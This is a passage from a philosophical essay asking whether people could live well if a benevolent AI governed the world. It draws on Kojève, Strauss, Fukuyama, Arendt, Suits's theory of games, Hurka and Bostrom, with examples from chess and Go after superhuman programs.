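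In a later edition, Kojève added a second note, in which he changed his mind twice. He now found his earlier description contradictory, because if people became animals, their art, love and play would become animal too. They would build as birds build nests, and give concerts as frogs and cicadas do. They would be content but could not be called happy. Their speech would be signals like those of bees, so they would no longer understand the world or themselves. For about a decade he believed this was already happening. After several trips to the United States and the Soviet Union between 1948 and 1958, he concluded that the American way of life was the life of the end of history, and that the Russians and Chinese were Americans who hadn't yet got rich.

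Kojève changed his mind again after a trip to Japan in 1959. As he saw it, the country had lived for almost three centuries without civil or foreign war. Its nobles had stopped risking their lives and had not begun to work, but nothing about them was animal. They practised demanding disciplines with no practical or political purpose, such as Noh theatre, the tea ceremony and flower arrangement. Kojève called this snobbery, and observed that "no animal can be a snob". He concluded that people could remain human after the end of history by living up to forms that nature didn't require, and he expected the West to learn this from Japan.

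This is a poor account of Japan, since peasants revolted many times under the shoguns and many samurai worked as officials. Stoekl (1994), in *‘Round Dusk*, raises a more philosophical problem. He observes that the snobs, unlike the contented animals of the earlier note, need each other, because a snob wants recognition even when it means nothing. They therefore form a society of some kind. But Kojève had defined human beings by their part in history. If the Japanese nobles could live as they did without any reference to that history, he has no grounds under his own definition for calling them more human than the bees.

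The simplest solution is to give up the definition. Ruth might abandon a production because her last one was sentimental, which a blackbird building a nest would not do. Her actors argue about whether a character deserves pity, and settling the world's large affairs doesn't answer that question. Kojève expected such arguments to end because he believed that people at the end of history would possess the final truth. Under this arrangement, the AI makes the large decisions, but people don't gain the final truth as a result. An AI that gave a convincing answer to every question might still produce something like the silence he described.

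Leo Strauss, a German-born political philosopher and a friend of Kojève's, debated these matters with him in print and in letters. In a 1950 letter, Kojève told him that the healthy inhabitants of the final state would be automata, satisfied with sport, art and eroticism, and that the state would lock up the sick ones. Strauss objected in his *Restatement* that this state would abolish the struggle and work that, by Kojève's own account, made people human. People would then lose their humanity in the state that was supposed to satisfy them. They would become what Nietzsche called last men, who are comfortable and want nothing great. *Okay, who's heard of Alexander Kojeve?* (2012), a blog post on the historian Mark Lilla's account of the quarrel, makes the same objection, that humanity ends when striving ends. Strauss expected that some people would always revolt against such a state, even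 with nothing better to replace it, and he thought the revolt might be the last noble deed open to them.

This is a good argument against Kojève because it uses his own premises, but it has less force against someone who never believed that struggle made people human. Strauss thought the best life was philosophy, which he understood as an awareness of the fundamental questions and an endless search for answers. That life doesn't require a share in government. Strauss feared that a world ruler would persecute philosophers, who would have no other country to flee to, but a benevolent AI that left thought free would not persecute them. The life he ranked highest would therefore fit inside a reserved domain, though ambitious people who want to do great deeds would have more trouble there.

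### Fukuyama's outlets for ambition

Francis Fukuyama adapted Kojève's thesis to the collapse of communism in 1989. According to *The Long View*, he took liberal democracy to be the universal state in which Kojève had said history would end. His book *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) is largely about the desire for recognition, which it divides into isothymia, the desire to be recognised as equal to others, and megalothymia, the desire to be recognised as superior to them. Democracies satisfy isothymia by giving everyone the same rights, but no system of equal rights can satisfy megalothymia.

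Fukuyama thought stable democracies gave such people harmless things to do. A man who might once have conquered a province can build a company, run for office, compete in sport or climb mountains. A mountaineer faces hardship and the risk of death much as a soldier does, but his success or failure doesn't affect history.

The arrangement would rule out running large companies and holding high office, the two outlets that come closest to real power because they affect the course of events. It would leave sport and mountaineering, as well as the arts, where people compete for fame at least as fiercely. Would these be enough?

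Art and play might be enough for people who mainly want admiration. Chess programs have been able to beat the world champion since 1997, but people still admire the champion for being the best human player, so being outperformed by machines doesn't seem to spoil this kind of recognition. Removing danger might spoil some of it. A dangerous climb impresses people partly because the climber could have died, and they may be less impressed once AI catches everyone who falls. Admiration also wouldn't satisfy people who want to change how others live, such as someone whose ambition is to abolish hunger or found an empire.

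Outlets such as sport have a doubtful record of keeping the peace. In 1973 the anthropologist Richard Sipes compared ten warlike societies with ten peaceful ones and found that combative sports were more common among the warlike. If sport drained off aggression, we would expect the opposite. Twenty societies are a small sample, and the comparison can't show what would happen if a warlike people gave up its sports. But Europe before 1914 had football leagues, alpine clubs and the new Olympic Games, and crowds in its capitals still cheered the outbreak of war.

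Fukuyama himself used those crowds as an example. He feared that people bored with peace and prosperity would fight against them simply because they couldn't imagine living without a struggle. If earlier generations had already won the just cause, their descendants might fight against it with modern weapons.

Ambitious people couldn't get very far under the arrangement, because the AI controls security. Peace would no longer depend on keeping them occupied, but they would spend their lives wanting something that a power they could never defeat had put out of reach. We don't know how many people would feel like this, or whether the desire would fade in children who grew up without examples of it. Yudkowsky suggests that later generations might have different emotions. That change would remove the frustration, though Strauss would probably have seen it as another way of producing the last man.

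The AI could treat everyone more evenly than any state has done, so the wish for equality looks easier to satisfy. But Rawls thought people's self-respect rested on equal citizenship, which includes sharing in making the laws. The people in Ruth's town have equal shares in governing the world only in the sense that none of them has any.

### Arendt and the festival committee

Hannah Arendt, a German-born political thinker who fled to the United States, would have looked for the missing good in action instead, which *The Human Condition* (1958) distinguishes from labour and work. People labour to produce what they soon use up, such as bread or clean clothes, and must begin again the next day. They work to make things that last, such as a table or a poem. They act when they start something among other people, through speech and deeds, and the others may join in, resist or take it somewhere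 new. Action shows who a person is in a way that a list of talents can't. Nobody can foresee where an action will lead or undo it afterwards, so people who act together need to be able to promise and to forgive.

Arendt worried that automation might produce a society of labourers without labour, who had forgotten the higher activities that would make their free time worth having. Under the arrangement, machines could take over labour and people could still choose to make plays and tables, but it is harder to tell whether they could still act in Arendt's sense, by taking part in public life with others.

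Arendt valued action for its own sake. In *On Revolution* (1963) she argued that many American revolutionaries had gone to their town assemblies partly because they enjoyed debating and deciding things with their equals, which they called public happiness. She admired Jefferson's late proposal to divide the counties into wards small enough for every citizen to take part. If she was right, nobody can be fully happy in private life alone. The obvious objection is that most people dislike meetings. Her examples are also mostly revolutionaries deciding the fate of a country, and they may have enjoyed the importance of the business.

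Greek cities under the Roman Empire are an older example of public life without grave decisions. They kept their councils, elections and festivals, and Tocqueville noted how active the empire's municipalities were. Plutarch held minor offices in his small home town and was proud of supervising deliveries of tiles and building stone. He knew what this public life lacked, and advised young politicians to remember that they governed as subjects of Rome and to leave stirring speeches about the battle of Marathon to the schools. But he thought they could still do honourable work by preventing strife within their cities.

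Ruth's festival committee could at least act, as Arendt describes action. Suppose it meets to decide whether to abolish the autumn procession, which the older families love but which used to mock the newcomers' grandparents. Ruth wants to abolish it. A baker she has known for twenty years defends it until a newcomer describes watching it from behind a curtain as a child. The baker then stands up and says he was wrong. The committee votes, by a majority of one, to keep the procession and let the newcomers lead it. Ruth loses the vote, and the baker's brother stops speaking to him. Nobody could have predicted any of this, and everyone in the room has learned something about the baker.

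The AI could keep the committee's decisions from having grave consequences in two ways. It could set limits in advance, such as forbidding the committee to expel anyone from the town or create a new kind of mind. Within those limits the committee's decisions would stand, even if they were foolish and half the town stayed away from the festival for a generation. Or the AI could watch the committee and step in whenever a quarrel seemed likely to do lasting harm. It might speak privately with the baker's brother, or arrange for the newcomer to speak on a day when people were calmer.

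With fixed limits, the committee would be much like a town council under national law, and its members would have to live with what they had done to each other. If the AI constantly repaired the results instead, they would be in the same position as Tomasz with his refilled treasury. They would have little to forgive, and their promises would bind them only until the AI found a smoother solution. Arendt thought that even the smallest deed could have unlimited consequences. An AI that reduced those consequences one by one would let people keep talking in public but take away much of what she meant by action.

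If the good of public life is acting with others, people need less for it than premise 1 demands. They need equals to argue with and decisions that won't be overturned, and a town can supply both without any share in history. This does not answer Constant, who wanted citizens to control their rulers and to feel responsible for strangers. It would not have fully satisfied Arendt either, since she thought free people lived without a ruler, and the members of the committee are equals only inside the hall. They could debate whether the AI should mine Europa and vote unanimously against it, but the vote would only record their opinion unless the AI chose to heed it.

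## Whether games are worth a life

Ruth's committee vote at least changes the form of the procession, but when she climbs a ridge she changes nothing for anybody else and ends the day where she began. People under the arrangement would have far more time for activities like climbing. In *The Grasshopper*, the philosopher Bernard Suits (2005) argued that people in a perfect world would have nothing else to do. The hero of the book, a comic dialogue first published in 1978, is the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants store food and dies when winter comes. Suits sides with the grasshopper, but he also anticipates the sandbox objection by having him foresee that many people would find a life of games unbearable.

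### What counts as a game

Suits thought that all games have something in common, whereas Ludwig Wittgenstein had claimed that they share only a family resemblance. By Suits's definition, someone plays a game when she tries to bring about a particular state of affairs using only the means the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means, and she accepts them just because they make the activity possible. He shortened this to "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

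A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole in the ground, a result that anyone could describe and bring about without having heard of golf. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin word for a game. The rules forbid the easy ways of reaching it, such as walking up to the hole and dropping the ball in. The golfer willingly accepts these rules because she couldn't play golf without them, and Suits calls this willingness the lusory attitude. Similarly, runners in a 200-metre race try to cross a line before the others, but the rules forbid cutting across the infield, and the runners accept the longer route because they want to race.

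An inefficient method is only a hardship unless the person using it has the right attitude. In *Games and the Good* (2006), Hurka and Tasioulas give the example of a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. He isn't playing, because he would use the machine if he could. He would be playing if he owned a machine but used a scythe because he loved it.

In every game, the players refuse an easier way to reach the goal. A machine that could do better is one more shortcut for them to refuse. Such a machine can end a job by making the worker redundant, but it doesn't change a golf match, because nobody needed the ball to be in the hole.

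By this definition, much of Ruth's life is also not a game. A machine could stage a better play, but she wants her neighbours to perform this one, and no machine could achieve that more quickly. Raising her son is an even clearer case. Suppose she believed he would be happier and kinder if the AI brought him up, and she kept the job only because she enjoyed the challenge. She would be treating his childhood as a game, and most of us would be appalled. But she has a better reason to raise him herself, which is that he wants his mother rather than the most efficient carer.

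### Why Suits's Utopia has only games

In Suits's Utopia, machines read people's minds and grant every wish instantly. Suits rules out work there, because nothing needs doing, and research, because people already know everything they could know. He also rules out moral effort, because nobody can suffer harm or injustice. Erspamer and Ridge (2021) write in *Are there really games in Utopia?* that Suits thought even art, love and friendship would disappear once every form of scarcity had gone.

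That would leave people very bored, with no reason to exert themselves. Games avoid this problem because a player wants the effort as well as the result. If a golfer wishes the ball into the hole and the machines put it there, she gets the result without playing the game. Games would therefore "retain enough effort in Utopia to make life worth living". Utopians could also take up the old trades as games. One of Suits's characters builds a house by carpentry, although he could order one by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Yorke (2018), in *Bernard Suits on Capacities*, calls such activities games-by-default and distinguishes them from games-by-design, which somebody invents to test particular abilities.

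Suits' argument that only game-playing would remain in Utopia is least convincing about love and friendship, since people want particular friends and not just good company. *Suits' Utopia and Human Sports* (2019) makes the more general criticism that game-playing would be possible in Utopia but not inevitable.

Suits's Utopia is in this respect a harsher test of whether people can live well, because it leaves them only games. Under the arrangement, people keep love, family and worship, and they still have limited time and can still be injured. If people could live well on games alone, they could surely live well under the arrangement, and they might do so even if games alone weren't enough.

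Erspamer and Ridge also find a contradiction in Suits's argument. Suits defines efficiency as spending as little as possible of some limited resource, but in Utopia nothing is limited. So no means can be less efficient than another, no rule can impose inefficiency, and nobody can play a game as Suits defines it. In later work, Suits described games as "scarcity generators", which may answer the objection. For example, a pack of cards has only four aces, even though the world has plenty.

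Erspamer and Ridge reply that inefficiency is always relative to a goal, and that neither of the goals in a game makes following the rules inefficient. One is the goal people can describe apart from the game, such as getting the ball in the hole. The machines can still achieve that without using anything scarce. The other is winning, but nobody can win except by following the rules, so the rules don't rule out a quicker way to win. Erspamer and Ridge suggest repairing the account with the philosopher Thomas Hurka's idea that players accept the rules because they make the activity difficult. A hole-in-one is hard no matter how many balls or how much time a golfer has. If they are right, the value of games in a world of plenty depends on whether difficulty is worth anything.

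### Delusion or oblivion

Early in *The Grasshopper*, the Grasshopper describes a recurring dream in which everyone alive is playing an elaborate game while believing they are going about ordinary business. As soon as he persuades anyone of this, that person ceases to exist. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, argues that most scholars of games have taken the definition of games from the book and ignored its stranger parts, including this dream.

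The dream returns at the end as a prediction about Utopia. Some Utopians decide that "if their lives were merely games, then those lives were scarcely worth living". They tell themselves that a house is more valuable if people built it than if computers did. They convince others and eventually pass laws against using the computers. In time, everyone believes that carpentry and science are vital tasks, and games become a way to fill the gaps between them. The Utopians escape the thought that their lives are games only by forgetting that it is true, and those who don't forget vanish as though they had never lived. In a Research Outreach account of her work, Deborah Vossen, who teaches the philosophy of sport in Nova Scotia, describes this as a choice between delusion and oblivion.

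This resembles premise 3 of the sandbox objection, which denies that anything in the reserved domains can make up for lacking a share in history. But the Utopians have obedient machines and make their own laws, so they suffer from redundancy but not subordination. They use their power only to make themselves necessary again. Anyone who thinks that shaping history gives life its meaning has to explain why it does so little for the Utopians. Perhaps there is hardly any history left to decide where nobody lacks anything.

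Suits wrote another story that fits premise 3 better, because its characters once helped shape history. Ivan and Abdul are generals who fought each other in several campaigns and have retired to a backwater called Rien-à-faire, French for "nothing to do". They take up sports and games, soon find the rules arbitrary, and begin to cheat. A game of chess turns into a brawl that lasts all night. They conclude that only a fight to the death would free them from artificial rules, and agree to start at dawn. The Grasshopper points out that the agreed starting time is itself a rule. Each then runs towards the other before dawn, perhaps to call off the fight or to win it by surprise, and they stop, unable to tell which.

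Mitchell reads the story as a satire on the idea that only a final victory counts. It also portrays men who can't find satisfaction in games because they used to command armies. People who grew up under the arrangement would have no such career to miss, so we learn more from Ivan and Abdul about its first generation than about later ones.

Neither story shows that a life of games lacks worth. Suits describes what some people would come to believe, and they might be mistaken. The Grasshopper would rather starve than work, and knowing that he is playing doesn't trouble him.

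### Ways out of the choice

Vossen thinks people could escape both outcomes if they had better games. Near the end of his vision, Suits imagines games so subtle and challenging that later generations would regard their inventors as Einsteins of play. Vossen proposes that the goal of such games should be what athletes call being in the zone, which she understands as a state of contemplating truth, beauty, love and other things good in themselves. The obstacles would also be mental, chiefly guilt and the wish to be special. Players would begin with their own thoughts, then change how they talk and act, and then bring others into the game, until everyone could stay in the zone.

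This gives the Utopians something worth doing, but only because the game now has an important goal. Helping other people towards truth and love would matter even if it were not a game. Vossen therefore partly concedes the ants' point that a life spent on trivial goals is not enough. And if the zone is mainly a state of mind, machines that can grant any wish could presumably put a Utopian in it. A Utopian who insisted on getting there unaided would again be playing a game with an unnecessary obstacle.

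Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, objects that nobody can picture the games that Suits recommends. As John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, reconstructs the argument on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, a vision of the future can give people a reason to pursue it only if they can understand it. Suits tells his readers to start designing the games of Utopia now, but he says hardly anything about them, and what he says about Utopia excludes most games that we know. Nobody there can suffer harm, which excludes boxing, and nobody can do wrong, which seems to exclude games of deceit such as Diplomacy. The games also can't be boring, which according to Yorke excludes noughts and crosses, because it has a known solution, and Snakes and Ladders, because it is pure luck. It even excludes chess, because people with unlimited time would exhaust it.

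Danaher thinks Yorke excludes too much. Doctors in such a world could repair a boxer's injuries, and a Diplomacy player who breaks a promise deceives nobody about what kind of game it is. A game that would bore people after a thousand years could entertain them for nine hundred, and they could then play another. A solution also does not spoil a game if only a machine can store it. Draughts partly supports him. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved by computer that perfect play on both sides leads to a draw, and people still play draughts because no human can memorise the proof.

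Yorke broadens the charge, arguing that a world without any practical needs would suit only beings very unlike us. People are animals that solve problems, and even Suits's Utopians have to eat and to keep boredom away. Danaher replies that Suits needs only a world with far fewer practical needs than ours, and that the very rich already give us some idea of it. But he adds that people are good at turning wants into needs, so once machines supplied food and shelter, they might pursue status just as desperately. The same could happen under the arrangement, where the best climber in Ruth's valley might be as anxious about her ranking as people now are about their rent.

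Yorke rejects Suits's claim that a life of games is the ideal human life, but he still accepts his advice to design better games. He pictures each person as a row of a hundred switches, one for every human capacity, some of which only a game can turn on. Before chess existed, for example, nobody could develop the skill of giving checkmate. Good games would help people develop more of their capacities than their ordinary circumstances allow. The advice seems sensible now, and it would be more urgent under the arrangement, because illness, danger and poverty would no longer turn on any switches.

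Danaher goes further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), arguing that the end of work could be good for people. They could try to keep up with the machines by merging with them, or they could leave practical problems to the machines and seek flourishing in games and other low-stakes pursuits. He prefers the second option, partly because games can offer skill, achievement and company without anybody's livelihood depending on the result. His defence is strongest against the view that dignity comes from employment, since many jobs involve little skill and offer poor company. It answers the political complaint less well, because the drawbacks of jobs don't justify handing over government to machines.

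Kolers (2015), in *The Grasshopper's Error*, argues that the best life is one played as a game. He means an open-ended role-playing game with smaller games inside it, and he thinks the quality of such a life depends partly on everyone in it being a player. On this view, calling life a game doesn't belittle it. Ruth could play the roles of mother, director and climber with complete seriousness. But someone who treated their neighbours merely as pieces would spoil the game, and so might a ruler who treated everyone that way.

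### What the sequel adds

Suits died in 2007 and left a second dialogue, *Return of the Grasshopper*, which Routledge published in full in 2023. According to the publisher, Suits offers games in it as a comfort against the fear of death. Sailors (2023) summarises the argument chapter by chapter in *Grasshoppers in the House*.

The first book left open the possibility that some people value work for its own sake and would want it even in Utopia. Suits now answers that they would be playing a game without knowing it. He lists six ways this can happen. For instance, a person may not realise what goal she is pursuing, or that she has ruled out an easier way to reach it, or she may never have drawn the obvious conclusion from things she knows. He then suggests that this is the actual human condition. People can't abolish death and other evils, but they can regard them as opportunities for action,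 much as a player regards an obstacle.

This is hard to accept as a description of present life. A surgeon who operates on a burst appendix would gladly use an easier way of saving the patient if one existed. Suits would be right about a surgeon who kept operating by hand after machines had become safer, but we would want to stop her.

Suits also discusses a Utopia in which people do work they love. He thinks such work would be "occupational methadone", a substitute that weans people off real work until they can enjoy games openly. In the closing scene, the ants have run out of things to do and beg the grasshoppers for help. The grasshoppers invite them in to play. The ants who learn to enjoy playing live happily, and the others stay outside and die.

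The sequel therefore restricts the choice between delusion and oblivion to one kind of person. Nobody under the arrangement would have to die outside the door, but an ant might spend eighty comfortable years wishing somebody needed him. Whether the arrangement is acceptable depends partly on how many people are ants, and on whether they were born that way or became so in a world where work was necessary. Suits doesn't answer these questions, and the answers would be hard to find out in advance.

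### What difficulty is worth

Hurka, who wrote the first part of *Games and the Good*, thinks that difficulty is good in itself, and that games are valuable because good games are hard. He thinks the Utopians who despaired were wrong to assume that an activity with a trivial goal must itself be trivial.

Hurka offers two arguments. The first starts from what people already count as an achievement. Tying a shoelace isn't one unless a disability makes it hard, and building a successful business is a greater one than making a single sale, largely because it is more complex and demanding. The second uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users any experience they like. A user may feel that she is climbing Everest when she isn't. Hurka concludes that people value a rational connection to reality, which means knowing how the world is and making it fit their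 aims through their own skill.

He illustrates this with arithmetic. Each goal a person achieves counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose Ruth's ascent has four small stages, two large ones, and the summit. Two small stages get her to the foot of the ridge, and the other two get her up it.

| Goals achieved | Units each | Total |
|---|---|---|
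| 4 small stages | 1 | 4 |
| 2 large stages, each with 2 small ones as means | 1 + 2 = 3 | 6 |
| The summit, with 6 other goals as means | 1 + 6 = 7 | 7 |
| The whole climb | | 17 |

Seven unconnected feats would be worth only seven units. If bad weather forces the climber to turn back just below the top, she keeps ten of the seventeen units. Hurka doesn't suppose that anyone could actually measure a climb like this. The model shows how an activity can gain value from the way its parts fit together, even though standing on a mountaintop is worth nothing in itself. Someone who plays for love of the challenge adds a further good, because on Hurka's view it is good to love a good thing for what makes it good.

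But suppose Ruth climbs the same ridge in the same weather to reach a child who has been lost since the day before. The climb is just as difficult, and she also saves a life. Hurka thinks the valuable result makes the activity itself better, apart from the good it does the child. He says we should admire Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela, however hard chess may be. People in Suits's Utopia could go through every medical procedure, but they couldn't have the good of curing someone who would otherwise have stayed ill.

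Under the arrangement, a rescue drone would get to the child first. Ruth would lose the extra worth of a rescue but keep the worth of a hard climb, so on Hurka's account her climb would lose only part of its worth. He compares this to the philosopher G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world would contain no compassion for real suffering, because it would contain no suffering. Compassion is a great good, but nobody would bring back cancer to create more of it. A Utopia that lacks one kind of value may still be better overall than any world that has it.

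The size of the loss depends on what a person does now. A doctor or a reformer could lose most of what makes her work admirable. If a manager spends thirty years persuading people to drink one brand of cola instead of another, Hurka thinks the goal is already trivial, and any worth in the work itself comes from its difficulty. The manager's salary may also feed his children, which is not trivial. Hurka doesn't say how much difficulty would make up for a loss of good results, so we can't tell from his account whether a life of excellent games would be nearly as good as a life of useful work or much worse.

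His argument also gives the objector too little support for premise 3. Games lack a valuable result, but a result can be valuable without being historic. When Ruth comforts her son after a nightmare, he is better off, and probably nobody else could have comforted him as well. People could still achieve such results in the reserved domains, unless the AI regularly achieved them first.

The philosopher Gwen Bradford, whose work influenced Hurka's, gives a fuller account in *Achievement* (2015). In her view, an achievement is a difficult process that competently brings about some product. Winning the lottery doesn't qualify, because the winner has done nothing difficult and doesn't know how to win again. For her, difficulty depends on how intense the effort is and how long it lasts. She thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise the will and reason, which are among the "special human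 features" (quoted in Yorke) whose development makes a life good.

Bradford's account is encouraging for people whom machines have made redundant, because the will can work just as hard for a pointless goal. It is also fair to beginners, since a hill that is easy for an experienced climber may take all of a convalescent's strength. But the account seems to overvalue pointless effort. A man who spends a week scrubbing a car park with a toothbrush makes an enormous effort, and few of us would call the week well spent. Bradford can reply that the task makes very little use of the man's reason. Hurka's model handles the case more directly, since it gives little weight to repeating the same small task.

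John Tasioulas, who wrote the second part of the paper, disagrees with Hurka. According to their abstract, Tasioulas holds that the main good in games is play, not achievement. This matters for anyone who is bad at games. Ruth's uncle has lost at cards every Thursday for forty years and still looks forward to the game all week. If Tasioulas is right, her uncle has the main good that cards can offer, and a machine that plays better could not take it from him.

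### Playing to win and playing for the struggle

In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, distinguishes two kinds of player, which helps explain how someone can care about losing a game. An achievement player plays because she wants to win, while a striving player takes on the desire to win because she wants the struggle. A striving player might find a book of unbeatable tactics for the board game he plays with his wife and put it back on the shelf unread, because he tries hard to win every evening but doesn't want winning to become easy. The best moment in Twister is when everyone falls over, but it is only funny if they were all trying to stay up.

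Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, explains that a striving player may care intensely about the goal during the game and lose interest in it afterwards. This suggests a third option for the Utopians, who thought they had to believe that carpentry was vital or else stop caring about it. A striving player cares without any false belief, and she knows she will stop caring when the game ends. She then returns to things she cares about in a more lasting way, and can judge from there whether the game was worth her time. This leaves a difficulty for people who have nothing but games, because they have no such lasting concerns to return to.

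Nguyen finds much of the value of games in the beauty of the player's own actions, including the harmony she feels when a challenge requires all her ability. Hurka objects that a novice climbing an easy rock face can feel this harmony as fully as an expert climbing a very hard one. The novice would then have no reason to improve, although players clearly think that improving matters.

Hurka also argues that a desire to win that lasts only as long as the game is often too weak to produce real pressure. A putt to win a championship feels different from the same putt on a practice green, and many players seek that pressure, usually by risking something that matters outside the game. He quotes the golfer Lee Trevino: "Pressure is when you play for five dollars with only two in your pocket."

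If he is right, insulation would make games worse. Nobody under the arrangement would have to fear having only two dollars, because the AI keeps everyone supplied. People could still lose a place in the team or the good opinion of friends, so some pressure would remain. But an AI that consoled every loser perfectly would take away something golfers want, even if it never affected where a ball landed.

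In his later book, *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores that give so much pleasure in games do so much harm in schools, offices and social media. Players can drop a game's simple goal when they finish playing, but people can't drop the simple measures that institutions give them, and in time a runner may care more about her step count than her health. Nguyen calls this value capture. A society that lived mainly by games could suffer badly from it. Ruth started climbing because she liked the ridge. If the AI ran a league table for climbers, and friends began to treat each other according to their rank, she might come to care more about points than the ridge and choose duller routes that scored higher, even though the AI had not forbidden her anything.

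### Chess and Go after the machines

Chess and Go let us test some of this, because machines have long been better than people at both. The turning point in Go came in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

People have kept playing chess despite nearly three decades of defeat by computers. Chess.com reported 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many accounts are idle or belong to people who have several, and the pandemic, a popular television series and live streaming all drew people in. The computers' superiority did not put off these new players, and free programs that find their mistakes may have attracted some of them.

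Go has fared worse. Japan's annual leisure survey counted over ten million players in the early 1980s and fewer than two million by the early 2020s. Most of the decline came before AlphaGo, so machines can't be the main cause, but they haven't reversed it either.

Professional Go players' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared, according to *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023). The study covered 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. A strong program estimated the chance of winning after each human move and after its own preferred move, and a smaller gap meant a better move. After superhuman programs appeared, the players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good.

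Sukwoong Choi and colleagues compared professionals' moves before and after the release of a strong Go program and found that play improved, most of all in the opening. This counts against the fear that people stop striving once they can't be the best. But the moves are judged by the program's own standard, so anyone who copies its habits will score well. Players can also prepare the opening at home more easily than the rest of the game, so some of the improvement may come from memory rather than better thinking.

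Chess players have complained for years that, at the top level, both players may repeat twenty moves that their computers found the week before. Some, including the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, now favour a version that Bobby Fischer proposed in 1996, in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order. This makes preparation nearly useless, so the players have to think from the first move. When machines made part of chess too easy, players changed the rules to make it hard again, as Hurka's account would lead us to expect.

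Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in November 2019, at thirty-six. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had also quarrelled for years with the Korean association that runs professional Go, so AI was probably not his only reason for retiring.

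Lee's remark about being number one sounds like an achievement player's complaint: he wanted to be the best, and no person could be any longer. But he also said that he had learned Go as a kind of art in which two players make something together, and losing that is a different loss. If he thought of himself as discovering how Go ought to be played, he was closer to a scientist than to a golfer, and AlphaGo left him in the same position as the scientists in Utopia, where computers already have the answers. Suits would say that Lee could carry on researching as a game by declining to look up the answers, but Lee didn't want to.

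Shin Jinseo, who was still a teenager when AlphaGo won, trained with the new programs and became the strongest player in the world. His Korean nickname puns on "artificial intelligence". Lee Sedol's retirement and Shin's success prove little about people in general, but they suggest that being surpassed by machines is hardest for those who formed their ambitions before the machines arrived.

We can't tell from either game whether people could live on games alone. Players also have jobs, elections and sick parents to think about, and most play chess as a rest from things that matter more. Professionals also need the money they earn from playing. The number of accounts is evidence that people enjoy chess as part of such a life, but not of how they would feel if chess and things like it were all they had. Each case also involves redundancy in only one activity, when people could still be useful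 in many others. Lee, for example, went on to design board games and took a post at a South Korean university.

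## Purpose when nothing needs doing

When Lee Sedol gave up professional Go, he could still teach and design board games. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world in which machines do those things better too, along with everything else. He assumes that people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well, so that no practical goal requires human effort any more. He calls this condition post-instrumental and asks what people would live for in it.

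Unlike Ruth, these people could change their surroundings, bodies and moods almost at will. They would also be more useless than she is, so any purpose they could find should be open to her too, unless it depends on those powers or on being in charge of the machines.

### Losing the job and then the hobby

In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy from deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do the paid work and people keep their pastimes. In deep redundancy, the pastimes also lose their practical point.

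Bostrom considers the loss of jobs the easier problem. Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, where, according to The Independent, the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese. Many people now have full refrigerators but still go to work. In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalls the economist John Maynard Keynes's prediction, almost a century ago, that people would become four to eight times richer and hardly need to work. Bostrom guesses that people work about a quarter less than they did then. They spent most of the gain on consumption, partly to outdo each other.

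That rivalry could continue without giving anyone a job. Two billionaires can't both own the longest yacht, and not everyone can come first in a contest. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) also notes this kind of limit. But if machines build yachts more cheaply than people do, wanting longer yachts won't put shipwrights back to work. A few jobs might survive because customers want a human being. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom suggests priests, prostitutes and politicians as examples.

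For everyone else he recommends a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, nature, sport, food and conversation. *Book review*, a post on LessWrong, mentions children and the retired, two of his examples of people who live without jobs and haven't failed at anything. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because someone who never works has no career to look back on, as a retired nurse does, and isn't growing up to do something, as a child is.

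Deep redundancy is a harder problem because much of what people do in their free time is also a kind of work. Ruth goes running to stay fit, but in a post-instrumental world tiny robots could condition her muscles while she slept. She studies Italian so she can speak it, but a machine could edit the language into her brain. Even shopping would lose its point if a machine could predict her tastes better than she could.

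Some of these shortcuts are much harder than others. To teach Ruth Italian overnight, a machine would have to read the connections between her brain cells, work out what they encode, plan changes that wouldn't damage her memories or personality, and then make them. Bostrom thinks this would take a mature superintelligence, and that until one exists people will learn best by reading, thinking and talking. Under the arrangement, people might never reach deep redundancy, because the AI decides all major medical questions and could refuse to edit brains.

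Parenting is the most troubling example. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis describes Bostrom's case of an AI nanny that responds to a child better than any parent and even has the right flaws. If children do best with the nanny, what Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting" always does them some harm. A mother could let the nanny do the laundry without guilt, but on this assumption she should apparently let it read the bedtime stories too.

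In the interview with Bi, Bostrom answers that a child and a parent already have a relationship, and that continuing it has value. Suppose a perfect copy replaced Ruth one night and her son never noticed. He would still have lost his mother, and people who care about truth in their relationships will think that matters. This seems right, but it is a better reason to continue existing relationships than to start new ones. A couple expecting a baby have hardly any relationship with it yet, and a child whom the nanny raised from birth wouldn't miss them. To justify raising the child themselves, they would have to argue that he gains something from having human parents that doesn't show up in how well he turns out, or that they may put their own wish for a family ahead of a small benefit to him. Parents already make the second kind of choice when they raise a child in the town they like rather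 than the one with the best schools.

### Pleasure, tea and golf

Bostrom offers five answers to anyone who fears that life would be empty in a world where nothing needs doing. They start with the easiest to supply and end with what might satisfy people who want a purpose that nobody invented for them.

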